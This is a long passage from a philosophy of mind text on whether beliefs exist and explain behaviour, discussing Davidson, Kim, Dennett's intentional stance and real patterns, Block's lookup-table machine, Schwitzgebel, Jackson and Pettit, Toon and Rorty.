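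John Campbell uses a related theory of causation due to James Woodward. On this theory, roughly, one thing causes another if we could change the second by intervening on the first. If we tell Jane that the woman across the street is a stranger, she will not wave. We can often change what people do by changing what they believe, without knowing anything about their brains. A follower of Kim will say that talking to Jane also changed her brain, and that this change stopped her from waving. That may be so, but it does not show that her belief made no difference, unless we already accept that there is room for only one explanation.

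#### Movements and actions

Davidson also argued from supervenience that mental properties make a difference, because a mental difference always involves a physical one, and physical differences affect what happens. Yalowitz objects that supervenience is supposed to mean that physical properties explain mental ones, so it cannot show that mental properties explain anything physical.

He thinks more highly of the reply that there are two things to explain, so the physical and intentional explanations do not compete. Physics can explain why Jane's hand went up, but not why she waved, because a wave is an intentional action, and we understand an action by learning the agent's reasons. If you asked Jane why she waved and she described her brain activity and muscle contractions, you would think she had misunderstood the question.

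This seems right about actions, but it fits awkwardly with many ordinary explanations that cross from the mental to the physical or back. When I am thirsty and decide to have a drink, my decision seems to explain why a glass of water moves towards my lips, and the movement of the glass is not an action. In the other direction, brain damage can explain why someone believes that an impostor has replaced his wife. If reasons explain only actions, and physical causes explain only movements, we need another account of these cases. Yalowitz accepts that more work is needed here. It would also be odd if the interaction principle, with which the argument started, were true only of events and never helped to explain why anything physical happened.

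Davidson has a further reply to the critics, since he holds that nothing counts as a reason unless it is the kind of thing that causes actions. On this view, we know that reasons are causes before we ask whether they are physical. Anyone who uses the argument for monism to show that reasons have no effects is therefore denying one of the argument's premises. But this reply only states what Davidson is committed to, so it does not answer a critic who is trying to show that his commitments are inconsistent.

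### Irreducibility and elimination

Davidson and Churchland agreed that beliefs are unlikely to reduce to anything in the physical sciences, but drew opposite conclusions about whether to keep the vocabulary of belief. Irreducibility alone cannot settle the question, since both demons and predators may be irreducible and we believe only in predators. Davidson's further reason for keeping the vocabulary is our interest in understanding people as agents. He says that even someone who knew the entire physical history of the world might be unable to predict or explain a single mental event, described as mental. If we want to know why Jane waved, a physical description cannot replace an explanation in terms of her beliefs and desires.

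Churchland could reply that an astronomer cannot explain why someone's horoscope came true either, and that this is no reason to keep astrology. We need a kind of explanation only if there is something for it to explain, and Davidson assumes that there is. His interaction principle, that some mental events have physical causes or effects, implies that there are mental events. An eliminativist who thinks that nobody has ever decided or noticed anything will therefore reject it. Anomalous monism can show that beliefs do not have to be reducible to exist. That is a good answer to Churchland's argument from poor fit, but it does not show that beliefs exist.

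If the causal objection succeeds, Davidson is in a worse position, because he argued in 1963 that a reason explains an action only if it causes it. If Kim is right that being a desire or a belief never makes any difference to what happens, then the reason we give for Jane's wave explains it no better than the reasons she did not act on. Many philosophers think that we should believe in mental properties only if they have causal powers, and they would conclude that neuroscience should replace talk of belief and desire.

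The exclusion argument may prove too much. If only properties that appear in strict laws have a causal role, then neural properties have none either, since nobody expects strict laws about neurons. The same would be true of the properties of hearts and earthquakes. Someone who finds that absurd has a reason to doubt the argument, even without knowing which premise is false.

The conclusion that there are no beliefs also depends on the premise that whatever has no effects does not exist. Honderich's pears were green, although their colour made no difference to the scale. Similarly, Jane could have wanted to greet her friend even if this desire had nothing to do with why her hand went up. But that would be a disappointing way to save belief and desire, because we wanted to use them to explain what people do.

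## Belief talk that predicts without describing a mechanism

Whether beliefs explain what people do depends partly on what an explanation has to contain. Many philosophers of neuroscience think that the best explanations describe mechanisms. A mechanistic explanation shows how a system produces some behaviour by describing its parts, what each part does and how the parts are organised. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver gave an influential account of such explanations in 2000. An old-fashioned thermostat, for example, contains a strip of two metals, one of which expands more than the other when heated. As the room warms, the strip bends until it breaks an electrical contact, which switches off the boiler.

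"She took an umbrella because she believed it would rain" tells us nothing like this about the inside of the woman. An eliminativist could therefore argue:

1. A mechanistic explanation names a system's parts, their activities and their organisation.
2. An explanation by belief names none of these.
3. So an explanation by belief is not a mechanistic explanation.
4. Only mechanistic explanations explain what a system does.
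5. So beliefs explain nothing that people do.

Some realists would object to step 2. If Fodor is right that a belief is a sentence in the head, then anyone who mentions a belief mentions a part. Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver argued in 2011 that functional explanations in psychology are sketches of mechanisms, with gaps for neuroscientists to fill. But the neighbour who explains the umbrella has no opinion about what is in the woman's head, and this doesn't seem to make the explanation worse.

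Most of the dispute is about step 4, which is much stronger than the steps before it. Nobody in eighteenth-century Königsberg could take a walk that crossed each of the city's seven bridges exactly once, because all four areas of land had an odd number of bridges and such a walk is possible only if at most two of them do. We don't need to describe how people walk to explain why every attempt failed. So some good explanations are not mechanistic, but it doesn't follow that explanations by belief are among them. Dennett has done more than anyone to argue that they are.

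### Three ways to predict a chess move

Dennett's 1971 essay "Intentional Systems", reprinted in *Brainstorms* (Dennett, 1981), describes three ways someone playing against a chess computer might predict its next move. She could in principle take the physical stance and use physics to trace the effects of the electrical input through every component until the machine prints its reply. If she knows the program, she can take the design stance, ignoring the materials and working out what the program will do, assuming that nothing breaks. The best chess programs were already too complicated for that in 1971, even for the people who wrote them. Her best hope is to take the intentional stance, which means working out the most rational move, given the rules, the position and the aim of winning, and expecting the machine to make it.

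Each step away from physics makes prediction easier but adds a way for it to fail. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has springs or a battery, but not if someone has pumped it full of liquid helium. A prediction from the intentional stance can fail for the same kind of reason, or because the program plays badly.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, explained how to predict behaviour using the intentional stance. We first decide to treat something as a rational agent. We then work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want. Finally, we predict that it will do whatever would best serve those desires if those beliefs were true. The main rule for belief is to ascribe all the truths relevant to the agent's interests that its experience has made available. For example, a woman who has just looked at a black sky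 ought to believe that it will rain. We therefore start by assuming that people are mostly right, as Davidson's radical interpreter does.

When we say that someone has a false belief, we need to explain how they came to hold it, and that explanation relies mainly on their true beliefs. If a man in a bar wrongly thinks there is a snake on the next stool, he is probably right that he is in a bar, that there is a stool beside him and that he seems to see a snake on it. Dennett tells of a man who rang a biologist from a bar to settle a bet about whether rabbits are birds, and swore when he heard that they are not. We hesitate to say that he really believed rabbits were birds, because it is hard to imagine how he could have come to believe it.

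Dennett argued that belief talk is more than a makeshift for creatures who don't know enough physics. He told a story, part of which appears in *The intentional stance*, a Lancaster University page, about a Martian who can predict everything physically. The Martian and a human watch Mrs Gardner answer a call from her husband, who is coming home within the hour and bringing his boss to dinner. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out. The Martian can predict this only after an enormous calculation, and cannot see how anyone could do it without one. But the calculation follows one set of particles along one route, so the Martian misses the fact that Mr Gardner would still have arrived with his boss if he had come by another road, in a taxi or on foot.

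### The program that brought its queen out

In "A Cure for the Common Code?", Dennett reports a conversation with the designer of a chess program, who said of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. The rival program contained many explicit representations, but none meant anything like "I should get my queen out early", and its habit resulted from everything else it did.

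This is an objection to Fodor's language of thought hypothesis and a counterexample to the idea that a useful description of what a system thinks must correspond to one of its parts. Someone who searched the code for the program's opinion about its queen would find nothing, but that would not mean the designer had made a mistake.

Fodor could reply that "thinks" is loose talk here, and that a program with a real opinion would have a line of code for it. But people have many opinions that they have never put into words, even to themselves. Dennett's example is that zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats. His readers had believed this for years, though it had probably never occurred to any of them, and it is implausible that each of them had stored a sentence about it.

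Our habit of talking in sentences may make beliefs look more sentence-like than they are. If a customer asks for some baked beans and the waiter asks how many, the customer has to name a number, though he never wanted any particular number. Dennett thinks something similar happens with belief. Other people constantly press us to say exactly what we think, so we produce a sentence that is often more definite than the state of mind behind it.

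### Five black squares

A critic may still suspect that the queen's early exits are the only fact here, and that the program's "opinion" is only the observer's interpretation. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tried to say when a pattern is really there. He had a computer print ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black and ten white along each row, to make five black squares with white squares between them. He printed six versions, or frames, in which the computer corrupted some of the dots at random: 25% in frame A, 10% in B, 25% in C, 1% in D, 33% in E and 50% in F.

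We can send someone an exact copy of any frame by listing all 900 dots, using one bit (a single yes-or-no answer) for each. Dennett takes his definition of randomness from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. A frame is random if no shorter description specifies it exactly. Otherwise it contains a real pattern, whether or not anyone has noticed it. For frame D we could say "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for dots 57, 88…". It takes ten bits to pick out one dot in 900, so listing the nine wrong dots in frame D takes about 90 bits.

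Listing the wrong dots one by one works badly for the other frames. Frame B has about 90 of them, which would already cost 900 bits, though anyone can see the squares. A better method is to number all the possible sets of wrong dots and send the number of the right set. If there are k wrong dots, we need about

10 + log₂ C(900, k)

bits, where C(900, k) is the number of ways to choose k dots out of 900, and the first ten bits tell the receiver what k is. Dennett gave no totals, but we can work them out if we allow, say, 40 bits for describing the squares themselves:

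| Frame | Noise | Wrong dots | Bits for the wrong dots | Total bits | Saving on 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 9 | 80 | 120 | 780 |
| B | 10% | 90 | 428 | 468 | 432 |
| A and C | 25% | 225 | 735 | 775 | 125 |
| E | 33% | 297 | 828 | 868 | 32 |
| F | 50% | 450 | 905 | 945 | −45 |

At 50% noise, a description that mentions the squares is longer than one that ignores them. By this test, frame F no longer contains the pattern, although the same program produced it. Tyler Millhouse tried something similar with six image files of 65 KB each. The website Geometry Matters gives their compressed sizes as 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 KB as the noise increased.

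The saving for frame E depends on the allowance of 40 bits for describing the squares. If our code needed 80 bits, there would be no saving and so, it seems, no pattern. The choice of code matters less on larger grids, because the saving grows with the number of dots while the description of the squares stays the same length. On a grid ten times the size, describing the squares in frame E would save bits in either code. For small samples, though, whether a pattern is real can depend on the language we use to describe it.

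We can apply this to belief by analogy, with a complete record of someone's movements one morning corresponding to the list of 900 dots. "She thinks it will rain" is a short description that covers her taking the umbrella, bringing in the washing and putting off a picnic, though we have to allow for exceptions, such as her forgetting the washing. No one knows how to measure how many bits this description saves. But Dennett points out that the saving must be enormous even when we only predict that someone will duck if we throw a brick at him.

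### What produces the pattern

Dennett's program printed perfect squares and then added noise to them. Fodor thinks of belief in much the same way, as a precise pattern of sentences in the brain that people's slips and distractions obscure. But Dennett also made similar squares by a different process. He started with black dots clustered around five positions, so that the frame had dark and light regions but no edges. The computer then repeatedly picked three dots in a vertical line and gave all three the colour of the majority. After enough rounds, this produced fairly sharp black squares, although no part of the process stored squares or aimed to produce them.

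If people are like this second set of frames, their behaviour could fit the pattern of belief and desire well even if no inner process follows that pattern. Natural selection and learning could have produced the fit. Dennett compares this to the way a bird's wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics, although no bird contains a statement of those principles.

He also used the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life to show that patterns can matter in a world whose physics we know completely. The world is a grid of square cells, each on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on comes on, a cell with exactly two stays as it was, and every other cell goes off. Some arrangements of cells keep their shape as they travel across the grid, and one could in principle use them to build a computer that plays chess. William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing machine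 containing such a computer would take up about 10¹³ cells. Someone who knew only the rule could predict everything this configuration would do, one cell at a time, but someone who realised it was playing chess could guess its next move in a few seconds, with some risk of error.

### From prediction to explanation

All this concerns prediction, but step 4 was about explanation. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm but does not explain it. If beliefs were like barometer readings, an eliminativist could admit that belief talk is useful and still say it explains nothing.

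In a footnote, Dennett rejects the suggestion that beliefs, on his view, have no effects. He says a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more people in New York can read it. Changing the colour of the letters would affect the crowd less than changing what the sign means to passers-by. He concludes that anyone who has found a predictive pattern of this kind has found a causal power.

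That does not hold in general, since the barometer also belongs to a predictive pattern but does not cause storms. But the example supports a better argument. Pushing the barometer's needle down does not bring a storm, whereas changing what people believe about lunch changes where they go. This is the kind of test used in Woodward's theory of causation, and beliefs pass it but barometers do not. Kim's exclusion argument does not threaten beliefs in particular, since it would apply equally to hearts and earthquakes. Step 4 therefore looks false, or at least no better supported than the denial that the sign filled the restaurant because people thought the food was free.

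### Realism or instrumentalism

Critics have long complained that Dennett will not say whether beliefs exist. His statements seem to move between realism about beliefs and instrumentalism, which treats belief talk as only a device for prediction. In 1971 he wrote that an intentional system need not *really* have beliefs and desires, and that we could just as well call them "belief-analogues". Ten years later he held that anything is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word" if we can predict its behaviour reliably and extensively from the intentional stance.

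Dennett's favourite comparison, of beliefs to centres of gravity, has not settled whether beliefs are real. Centres of gravity are points, not pieces of matter. Peter Smith objected that they are only useful fictions, while Dretske objected that they are perfectly real. Dennett answered that some such points deserve more respect than others. The centre of the smallest sphere containing every sock he had ever lost exists as much as a centre of gravity does, but no one has any use for it.

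Dennett calls his position "mild realism", and his example of a woman called Ella shows how mild it is. Brown and Jones each have an account of what Ella believes and wants. The accounts mostly agree, and over the years each predicts her behaviour well, with occasional failures that Brown and Jones treat as noise. One day Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself and Jones predicts that she will not. If she does, this need not show that Brown had understood her better, because Jones may have been right on other occasions when Brown was wrong. According to Dennett, there may be no further fact about which of them described her real beliefs.

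Both men can have good reasons for keeping their own account. Suppose they bet £1 at a time at even odds. Jones uses a simple pattern and is right 67% of the time, so he gains £34 on every hundred bets. Brown uses a complicated pattern and is right 95% of the time, so he gains £90. But if Jones can make three bets while Brown works out one, Jones earns £102 in the time Brown earns £90.

Davidson thought that this indeterminacy was harmless. Two good interpretations of Ella would be like the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperature. Dennett objects that Brown and Jones predict different things, whereas switching temperature scales never changes a prediction. He seems right that the cases differ, but it is not clear that he has described two equally good accounts. An interpreter who learned of Ella's death would reconsider what she had said and done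 in the preceding months, and would not usually find that both accounts still made equal sense of it. Dennett's objection requires the accounts to remain equally good given all such evidence, and he argues only that this is possible.

John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, argued in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) that philosophers destroy concepts like belief by demanding to know how they would apply in every conceivable state of the world. He thought such concepts have meaning only within approximate theories. On this view, the lack of an answer about Ella is no reason to deny that she has beliefs, just as the lack of an exact boundary is no reason to deny that there are mountains. Millhouse (2021) found it unclear how far Dennett's appeal to real patterns commits him to realism, and proposed a stricter test. A physical system has a pattern if a short program can translate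 the system's states faithfully into the pattern. Requiring the program to be short excludes interpretations in which the translation, rather than the system, supplies the pattern.

Mild realism is strong enough for the dispute about elimination, because it implies that the neighbour's remark about the umbrella is true, provided that the pattern is there. Dennett does not defend every mental term in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his 1978 argument that our concept of pain may pick out nothing real. We assume that no one can be wrong about being in pain and that pain is awful, but some patients on morphine report severe pain that they do not mind. He thinks that the concept of pain, unlike the concept of belief, makes demands that nothing can meet.

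### The thermostat

If everything we can predict from the intentional stance has beliefs, far too many things may count as believers. Dennett himself says that a thermostat turns off the boiler once it believes the room is warm enough. He even applies the strategy to lightning. An electrician once told him that it always "wants" to find the best way to the ground.

His first answer is that we should use the intentional stance only where it gains us something, and we can predict the thermostat just as well from its design. But this seems to make whether a thing has beliefs depend on what we know about it. If nobody had ever opened a thermostat, the intentional stance might be our best way to predict what it does.

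The philosopher Jonathan Bennett made the point more objective in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal that wants food may dig, climb, chase or wait, depending on what it perceives. No single bodily mechanism explains all of these and nothing else, but in each case the animal does what it thinks will get it food. Bennett's condition for explaining behaviour by belief and desire is that they unify it in a way that physiology does not. A thermostat does one thing in one way, and its bending strip explains all of it. The condition therefore excludes the thermostat, whether or not anyone has looked inside.

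Dennett also answers that thermostats and people differ by degrees. If we connected the same thermostat to a different device, we could say just as truly that it "believed" a tank was full enough. Suppose we add an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear for complaints about the cold, and enough knowledge of geography to expect a chill in Winnipeg in December. Each addition leaves fewer other things that its states could be about. At some point, he thinks, we have no good reason to deny that it has beliefs about the temperature. He doesn't need to say exactly where that point is, for the same reason that he doesn't need to say exactly when the frogs in the zoo began to detect pellets.

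### Block's table of answers

A harder case is a machine that we could predict very well from the intentional stance but that seems to have no thoughts. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) argues that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour, not only on what the behaviour is. The paper starts from Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Human judges are easily fooled. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning stock questions, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately.

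Block therefore dropped the judge and considered the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks. Weizenbaum's program fails this test as soon as someone probes it. The view also avoids some familiar objections to behaviourism. A person can pretend to be in pain, but it is hard to see how anything could keep up a perfect pretence of intelligence without being intelligent.

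Block then described a machine that has this capacity for, say, an hour. Its programmers write down every possible hour-long conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. The list is finite because people can type only so much in an hour. When you type a remark, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with it and prints the next line. When you answer, it finds one that begins with all three lines so far, and it continues this way until the hour is up. Philosophers call the machine Blockhead. It would reply sensibly throughout any hour-long conversation, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster and that the only intelligence involved was the programmers'.

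Nobody could build such a machine. If you could choose among 1,000 remarks at each of twenty turns, the programmers would have to prepare for 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, conversations, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. A defender of Dennett can say that any system of manageable size that talked so well would have to work in a more intelligent way. That is a good reason to trust the intentional stance in practice. But Dennett claimed to say what it *is* to be a believer, and such a claim should hold even for machines that could exist only in a larger universe.

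Block allows that believers may work differently from us. He imagines Martians who share our journals and films, and whose minds turn out to process information quite differently from ours. He says it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He rules out only some ways of producing the behaviour, such as looking it up.

Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), agrees that the machine is unintelligent, but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this, rather than its inner processes. He compares it to a man who woos someone by reciting lines that a friend whispers to him. It is doubtful that the comparison helps much, because we have to learn where a speaker's words come from to find out that he is reciting, which in the machine's case means looking inside.

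Suppose you tell the machine that your sister is a dentist, and half an hour later you mention a sore tooth. It suggests ringing her. We could have predicted this by supposing that it believed what you told it. If you had added that you were joking, it would have suggested something else, so even the test that separated beliefs from barometers does not exclude the machine. Bennett's condition does not exclude it either, since no part of the machinery deals specifically with your sister's job.

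The difference shows up only if we interfere with the inside of the machine. A technician could change the entry that the machine will use when you mention your tooth, and its answers in every other conversation about your sister would stay the same. Nothing in the machine connects these answers, which agree only because each programmer considered what you would have said. So the supposed belief predicts the machine's answers, but the programmers' beliefs explain why the answers agree. Good prediction is therefore not quite enough for belief. It seems reasonable to also require that the answers agree because of something in the system itself. This requirement is much weaker than demanding a separate inner sentence for each belief, and a network like Ramsey, Stich and Garon's could meet it.

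### Belief as a set of dispositions

Like Dennett, Eric Schwitzgebel keeps belief without requiring inner sentences. He has argued since the early 2000s that to believe something is to have, more or less, the dispositions that we associate with believing it. Someone who thinks it will rain is disposed to take an umbrella, to say "yes" if asked whether it will, to feel surprise if the sky clears and to infer that the match will be off. The feelings and inferences distinguish this view from behaviourism. Schwitzgebel also does not try to define belief without using other mental words, so Chisholm's objection to behaviourist definitions does not apply to his view. If the woman wants to get wet, she can leave the umbrella at home and still believe that it will rain.

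On this view, a belief ascription is false if the person's dispositions are not close to those that usually go with the belief. Suppose the woman carries the umbrella only because she has a bad knee and needs something to lean on. She leaves her washing outside and would be astonished if it rained. "She believes it will rain" is then false, even though it correctly predicted that she would carry the umbrella.

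In some cases of partial match, Schwitzgebel thinks neither "she believes it" nor "she doesn't" is right. His best-known example is Juliet, a philosophy professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent, yet is surprised when a black student says something clever and needs more evidence to think him bright than she would need for other students. A defender of inner sentences will say that Juliet either has the sentence about equality stored as a belief or does not. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we have described how she is disposed to speak, feel and judge, there is nothing more to find out.

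Citing a disposition explains a little, despite the common complaint that it explains nothing. Ryle held that to call a glass brittle is only to say that it breaks easily, and it would be odd to explain why it broke in those terms. But when we hear that a glass broke because it was brittle, we learn that it broke because of what it was like and not because someone hit it with a hammer, and we have reason to be careful with the next glass in the set. Likewise, the neighbour's remark about the umbrella gives us reason to expect other things of the woman besides the umbrella.

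### Program explanation

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit said more about how such an explanation could work. In papers from 1988 on, they used the example of a sealed glass flask that cracks because the water in it is boiling. Particular molecules break the glass by hitting a weak point hard enough. If those had missed, others would have broken it, because at that temperature there are always enough fast molecules. The temperature makes it practically certain that some molecules will break the glass, but adds no force of its own. Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature "programs for" the crack.

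Beliefs could program for actions in this way. Given what the woman believes and wants, some process in her nerves will get the umbrella into her hand, and if one process fails, for instance because she is carrying a bag in that hand, another will do it. Explaining her action by her beliefs and desires leaves out the mechanism, but it shows that the result did not depend on the mechanism's details, which a description of the mechanism would not show. The Martian missed the same thing about Mr Gardner.

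By this standard, "she took it because she believed it would rain" is false if her believing it did not ensure anything of the kind, even when she does believe it. Suppose she has a bad knee and also expects rain, but would have left the umbrella behind if rain had been her only reason to take it. Then her knee programmed for the umbrella and her belief did not. The account is thus stricter than Schwitzgebel's about explanations, though it can be combined with his view of who believes what. It also requires her to be in some state that plays the right role, and science could in principle show that there is none.

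It is less clear that programming answers Kim. He can say that the molecules crack the flask and that the temperature only lets us infer that some molecules would. Jackson and Pettit can accept this, because they claim that the temperature is relevant to the crack and worth citing, not that it competes with the molecules as a cause.

### Belief as make-believe

Adam Toon defended mental fictionalism, the view that belief talk is useful make-believe, in *Mind as Metaphor* (2023). According to Toon, when we talk about minds, we treat people as if they had notes and maps inside them, like the ones they write and draw, and consulted them before acting. This pretence is a vivid way to describe how people are inclined to behave, even if there are no such things inside them.

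He builds on Kendall Walton's work on make-believe. Someone who says that Brindisi is on the heel of the Italian boot tells us correctly where Brindisi is, though Italy is not literally a boot. Saying that Naples is on the heel would be a mistake. Fictionalists can distinguish correct from incorrect ascriptions of belief in the same way. On this view, "she believes it will rain" is literally untrue even of a woman who looks at the sky and runs for her umbrella. Within the make-believe, it is correct of her but not of the woman with the bad knee.

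An obvious objection is that pretending seems to be a mental state. To pretend that a log is a bear, a child has to imagine a bear and know that there isn't one. If nobody has mental states, nobody can pretend that people have them. An eliminativist who faces a similar charge can say that some future science will describe what she is doing when she denies that there are beliefs. The fictionalist cannot give this reply as easily, because pretence is part of her own theory. She could say that talk of pretending is itself make-believe, but she would then have to explain what people are really doing when they "pretend". A better reply is that joining in a game of make-believe mainly means following a public practice. People can speak correctly of the heel of Italy without picturing a boot. Toon would then need to explain, without appealing to beliefs about the rules, how people follow a practice.

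Even if that can be done, fictionalism seems to add little to the view that beliefs are dispositions. Toon and Schwitzgebel could agree about everything the woman is disposed to do, and about when the neighbour should say that she believes it will rain. They would disagree about whether the neighbour would be saying something true. That depends on whether ordinary speakers mean to claim that there is something like a note in the woman's head. We can apply Lycan and Pappas's test of whether people who used the old vocabulary were saying false things. Anyone who talks about the heel of Italy will admit, if asked, that Italy isn't really a boot. But if we ask the neighbour whether the woman really believes it will rain, the neighbour will probably say that of course she does, and point to the umbrella as evidence.

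## Rorty on representation, truth and the vocabulary of the mental

The American philosopher Richard Rorty (1931–2007) came to think that disagreements like the one between Toon and Schwitzgebel, over whether belief talk is literally true, are not worth having. He held that we should judge a way of talking by how useful it is to us, and stop asking whether it represents reality accurately. But he first became known for a theory according to which scientists might one day be right to say that there are no sensations.

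### Demons and sensations

In the early 1960s, some materialists held that sensations are strictly identical with brain processes. This means that whatever is true of a sensation is also true of some brain process, so if a pain is nagging, a brain process is nagging too, which critics thought made no sense. J. J. C. Smart tried to avoid the problem by translating reports of sensations into words that are neutral between mind and brain. Rorty (1965), in *Mind-Body Identity, Privacy, and Categories*, proposed instead that what people now *call* sensations may be brain processes. We say that what people used to call demonic possession is a form of psychosis, and we do not expect the psychosis to have a demon's properties. Rorty called this the "disappearance form" of the identity theory.

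Rorty imagined a tribe that blames each illness on a different demon. After eating sacred mushrooms, its witch-doctors see a blue demon with a long nose near epileptics and a fat red one near people with pneumonia. They give pneumonia patients a certain mould because they believe the red demon dislikes it. We would tell them that germs cause pneumonia and that the mushrooms cause hallucinations. But a clever witch-doctor could accept everything we say about germs and add that they make people ill only when a demon is there too, without making any false predictions. Rorty thought we could reply only that our account is simpler. If we kept the demons, we would have to explain why only witch-doctors see them and why germs need their help.

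Future scientists might likewise ask us to say "My G-fibers are firing" instead of "I'm in pain", because it would make life simpler. They need not accuse us of a mistake. Someone who calls a narwhal's tusk a unicorn's horn has a false belief about unicorns, but Rorty thought people who report pains have no comparable false belief. They would have been reporting brain processes all their lives without knowing it.

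An obvious objection is that tables are clouds of molecules and nobody infers that there are no tables. Rorty replied that we could in principle describe and predict things just as well without the word "table", as we can without "demon". He thought the only relevant difference was that dropping "table" would be monstrously inconvenient. A word that people use to report what they observe disappears only if the new explanations are so much better that changing our habits is worth the trouble, and if we can say what people were reporting when they used the old word. He did not expect talk of sensations to meet the first condition, and thought that only "a fanatical materialist" would give it up.

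Tartaglia (2010) points out in *Did Rorty's Pragmatism Have Foundations?* that this puts sensations in the same position as tables. Rorty agreed that tables exist, but he had set out to cast doubt on the existence of sensations. *After Metaphysics* raises the further problem that talk of brain processes could replace talk of sensations without loss only if we used talk of sensations just to describe and predict. Anyone who assumes this has already assumed that materialism is true.

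The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy refers readers to Ramsey's 2020 chapter "Was Rorty an Eliminative Materialist?" for doubts that he was one. The doubts are easy to understand if, as Ramsey holds elsewhere, an eliminativist must say that the old word refers to nothing real. On Rorty's theory, people who said they were in pain were reporting something real, and were not wrong in the way that believers in unicorn horns were. Pain therefore seems more like light, which science explained, than like demons, which it concluded do not exist.

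The theory also did not cover beliefs. Rorty excluded thoughts in a footnote because they raise separate problems about whether talk of meaning can be reduced to talk of linguistic behaviour. His model is also hard to extend to beliefs. When people stopped believing in demons, they could say that the witch-doctors had only hallucinated demons or thought that they saw them. Rorty called the mind a "great dumping-ground" for outdated entities. He saw that sensations could not be reclassified as mental, since they already are, and argued that they could be brain processes instead. An eliminativist about belief also needs to say what people have been reporting when they say what they believe, and she cannot answer that they merely believed they had beliefs.

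### The Antipodeans

In 1970, Rorty proposed that an event is mental because people treat someone's sincere report of it as beyond correction. A community could stop doing this, perhaps because brain scanners had proved more reliable than its members' reports. People would still say they were in pain, but by Rorty's standard there would be no mental events. *After Metaphysics* argues that this idea undermines the materialism it was meant to support. If social practice decides what counts as mental, it presumably decides what counts as physical too, so a change in practice cannot show that the world itself is purely physical.

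Rorty gave up both forms of the identity theory in *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979). He imagined a distant planet whose inhabitants, the Antipodeans, live and talk in most ways as we do but have never thought of themselves as having minds. Neurology was one of their first sciences to succeed, and when a child toddles towards a hot stove, its mother cries out that the child will stimulate its C-fibres. Philosophers arrive from Earth and argue about whether the Antipodeans feel pain. Some say that they have pains and call them C-fibre stimulations, and others that they have only the stimulations. No observation will settle the dispute, because the two sides agree about everything the Antipodeans say and do and about everything in their brains. Rorty concluded that we should drop the question, and that the two identity theories were "merely awkward attempts" to express our natural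 reaction to such people in philosophical jargon.

The Antipodeans still say that they believe, want and intend things, so the story is not an example of life without folk psychology. An Antipodean could explain why a neighbour took her umbrella by saying that she thought it would rain. But Antipodeans do not think that these verbs describe a special kind of inner state, any more than "having a cold" does. At most, the story shows that we could do without Descartes's idea of the mind as an inner arena that only its owner can observe.

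Rorty had also changed his mind about reference. In a 1976 essay that *After Metaphysics* discusses, he distinguished several things we might mean by it. In a casual sense, we refer to whatever we talk about, including Harry Potter. In a philosopher's sense, we refer only to what really exists, and the facts determine what that is. We also redescribe other people's talk for our own purposes, as when we say that the witch-doctors were really talking about hallucinations. Rorty's earlier theory had relied on the philosopher's sense, since it held that people could say true things about sensations even though the word "sensation" might pick out only brain processes. Without that sense, asking what "sensation" really refers to is asking which redescription suits us best. Stich reached a similar view about "belief" in 1991.

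### Against knowledge as accurate representation

In the 1979 book, Rorty mainly attacked the idea that to know something is to have an accurate picture of it in one's mind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Rorty* (2001) explains, he relied mainly on Sellars and Quine. He took from Sellars the point that causing a belief is different from justifying it. Rain on a window can cause a woman to believe that it is raining, but she has a reason for her belief only once she judges that the drops are rain. He took from Quine the point that evidence bears on our beliefs as a whole. If the barometer falls and no storm comes, we can give up our theory of storms or decide that the barometer is broken.

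The argument against representation goes roughly like this:

1. To check whether our beliefs as a whole are accurate, we would have to compare them with reality as it is apart from any belief or concept of ours.
2. Nobody can do this, because whatever we notice, we notice *as* something, and so already have a belief about it.
3. All we can do is justify some beliefs by means of others, to people who accept or reject our reasons.
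4. So calling our beliefs accurate explains nothing about why we should hold them that their justification does not already explain.
5. So we do not need the idea of accurate representation to understand knowledge.

Rorty called the resulting view epistemological behaviourism, which he described as explaining rationality and authority "by reference to what society lets us say". Philosophers who shared many of his doubts, including Hilary Putnam, John McDowell and Dennett, found this too strong. It seems to imply that people who all agreed that the earth was flat would know that it was. Rorty denied that this followed. He did not identify truth with agreement, and he accepted that the world exists independently of what we say about it. According to Huetter-Almerigi (2023), he even endorsed a version of the claim that the world is material and determinate. But he denied that the world, besides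 causing our beliefs, determines which vocabulary we should use.

The first two premises are plausible, and they count heavily against any attempt to certify all human knowledge from outside. But we often check one belief without trying to check all of them. Suppose a neighbour hears that the rain has passed to the north and sees the woman set off with her umbrella. He has to use his own concepts and may be wrong, but he can compare her belief with the weather itself and not just with his own belief about the weather. The argument shows that we cannot do this for everyone at once, but it does not show that accuracy never explains anything. In this case, the inaccuracy of her belief explains why she is carrying an umbrella she will not need.

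### Three uses of "true"

In "Pragmatism, Davidson and Truth" (1986), Rorty tried to show that we can use the word "true" without thinking of truth as a relation between beliefs and reality that explains why some beliefs succeed. He found three uses for it:

- The endorsing use expresses agreement, as when someone hears a forecast and says "That's true."
- The cautionary use reminds us that a belief can be justified and still let us down, as in "Your belief is well supported, but it may not be true."
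- The disquotational use lets us talk about sentences by talking about the world, as in "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white."

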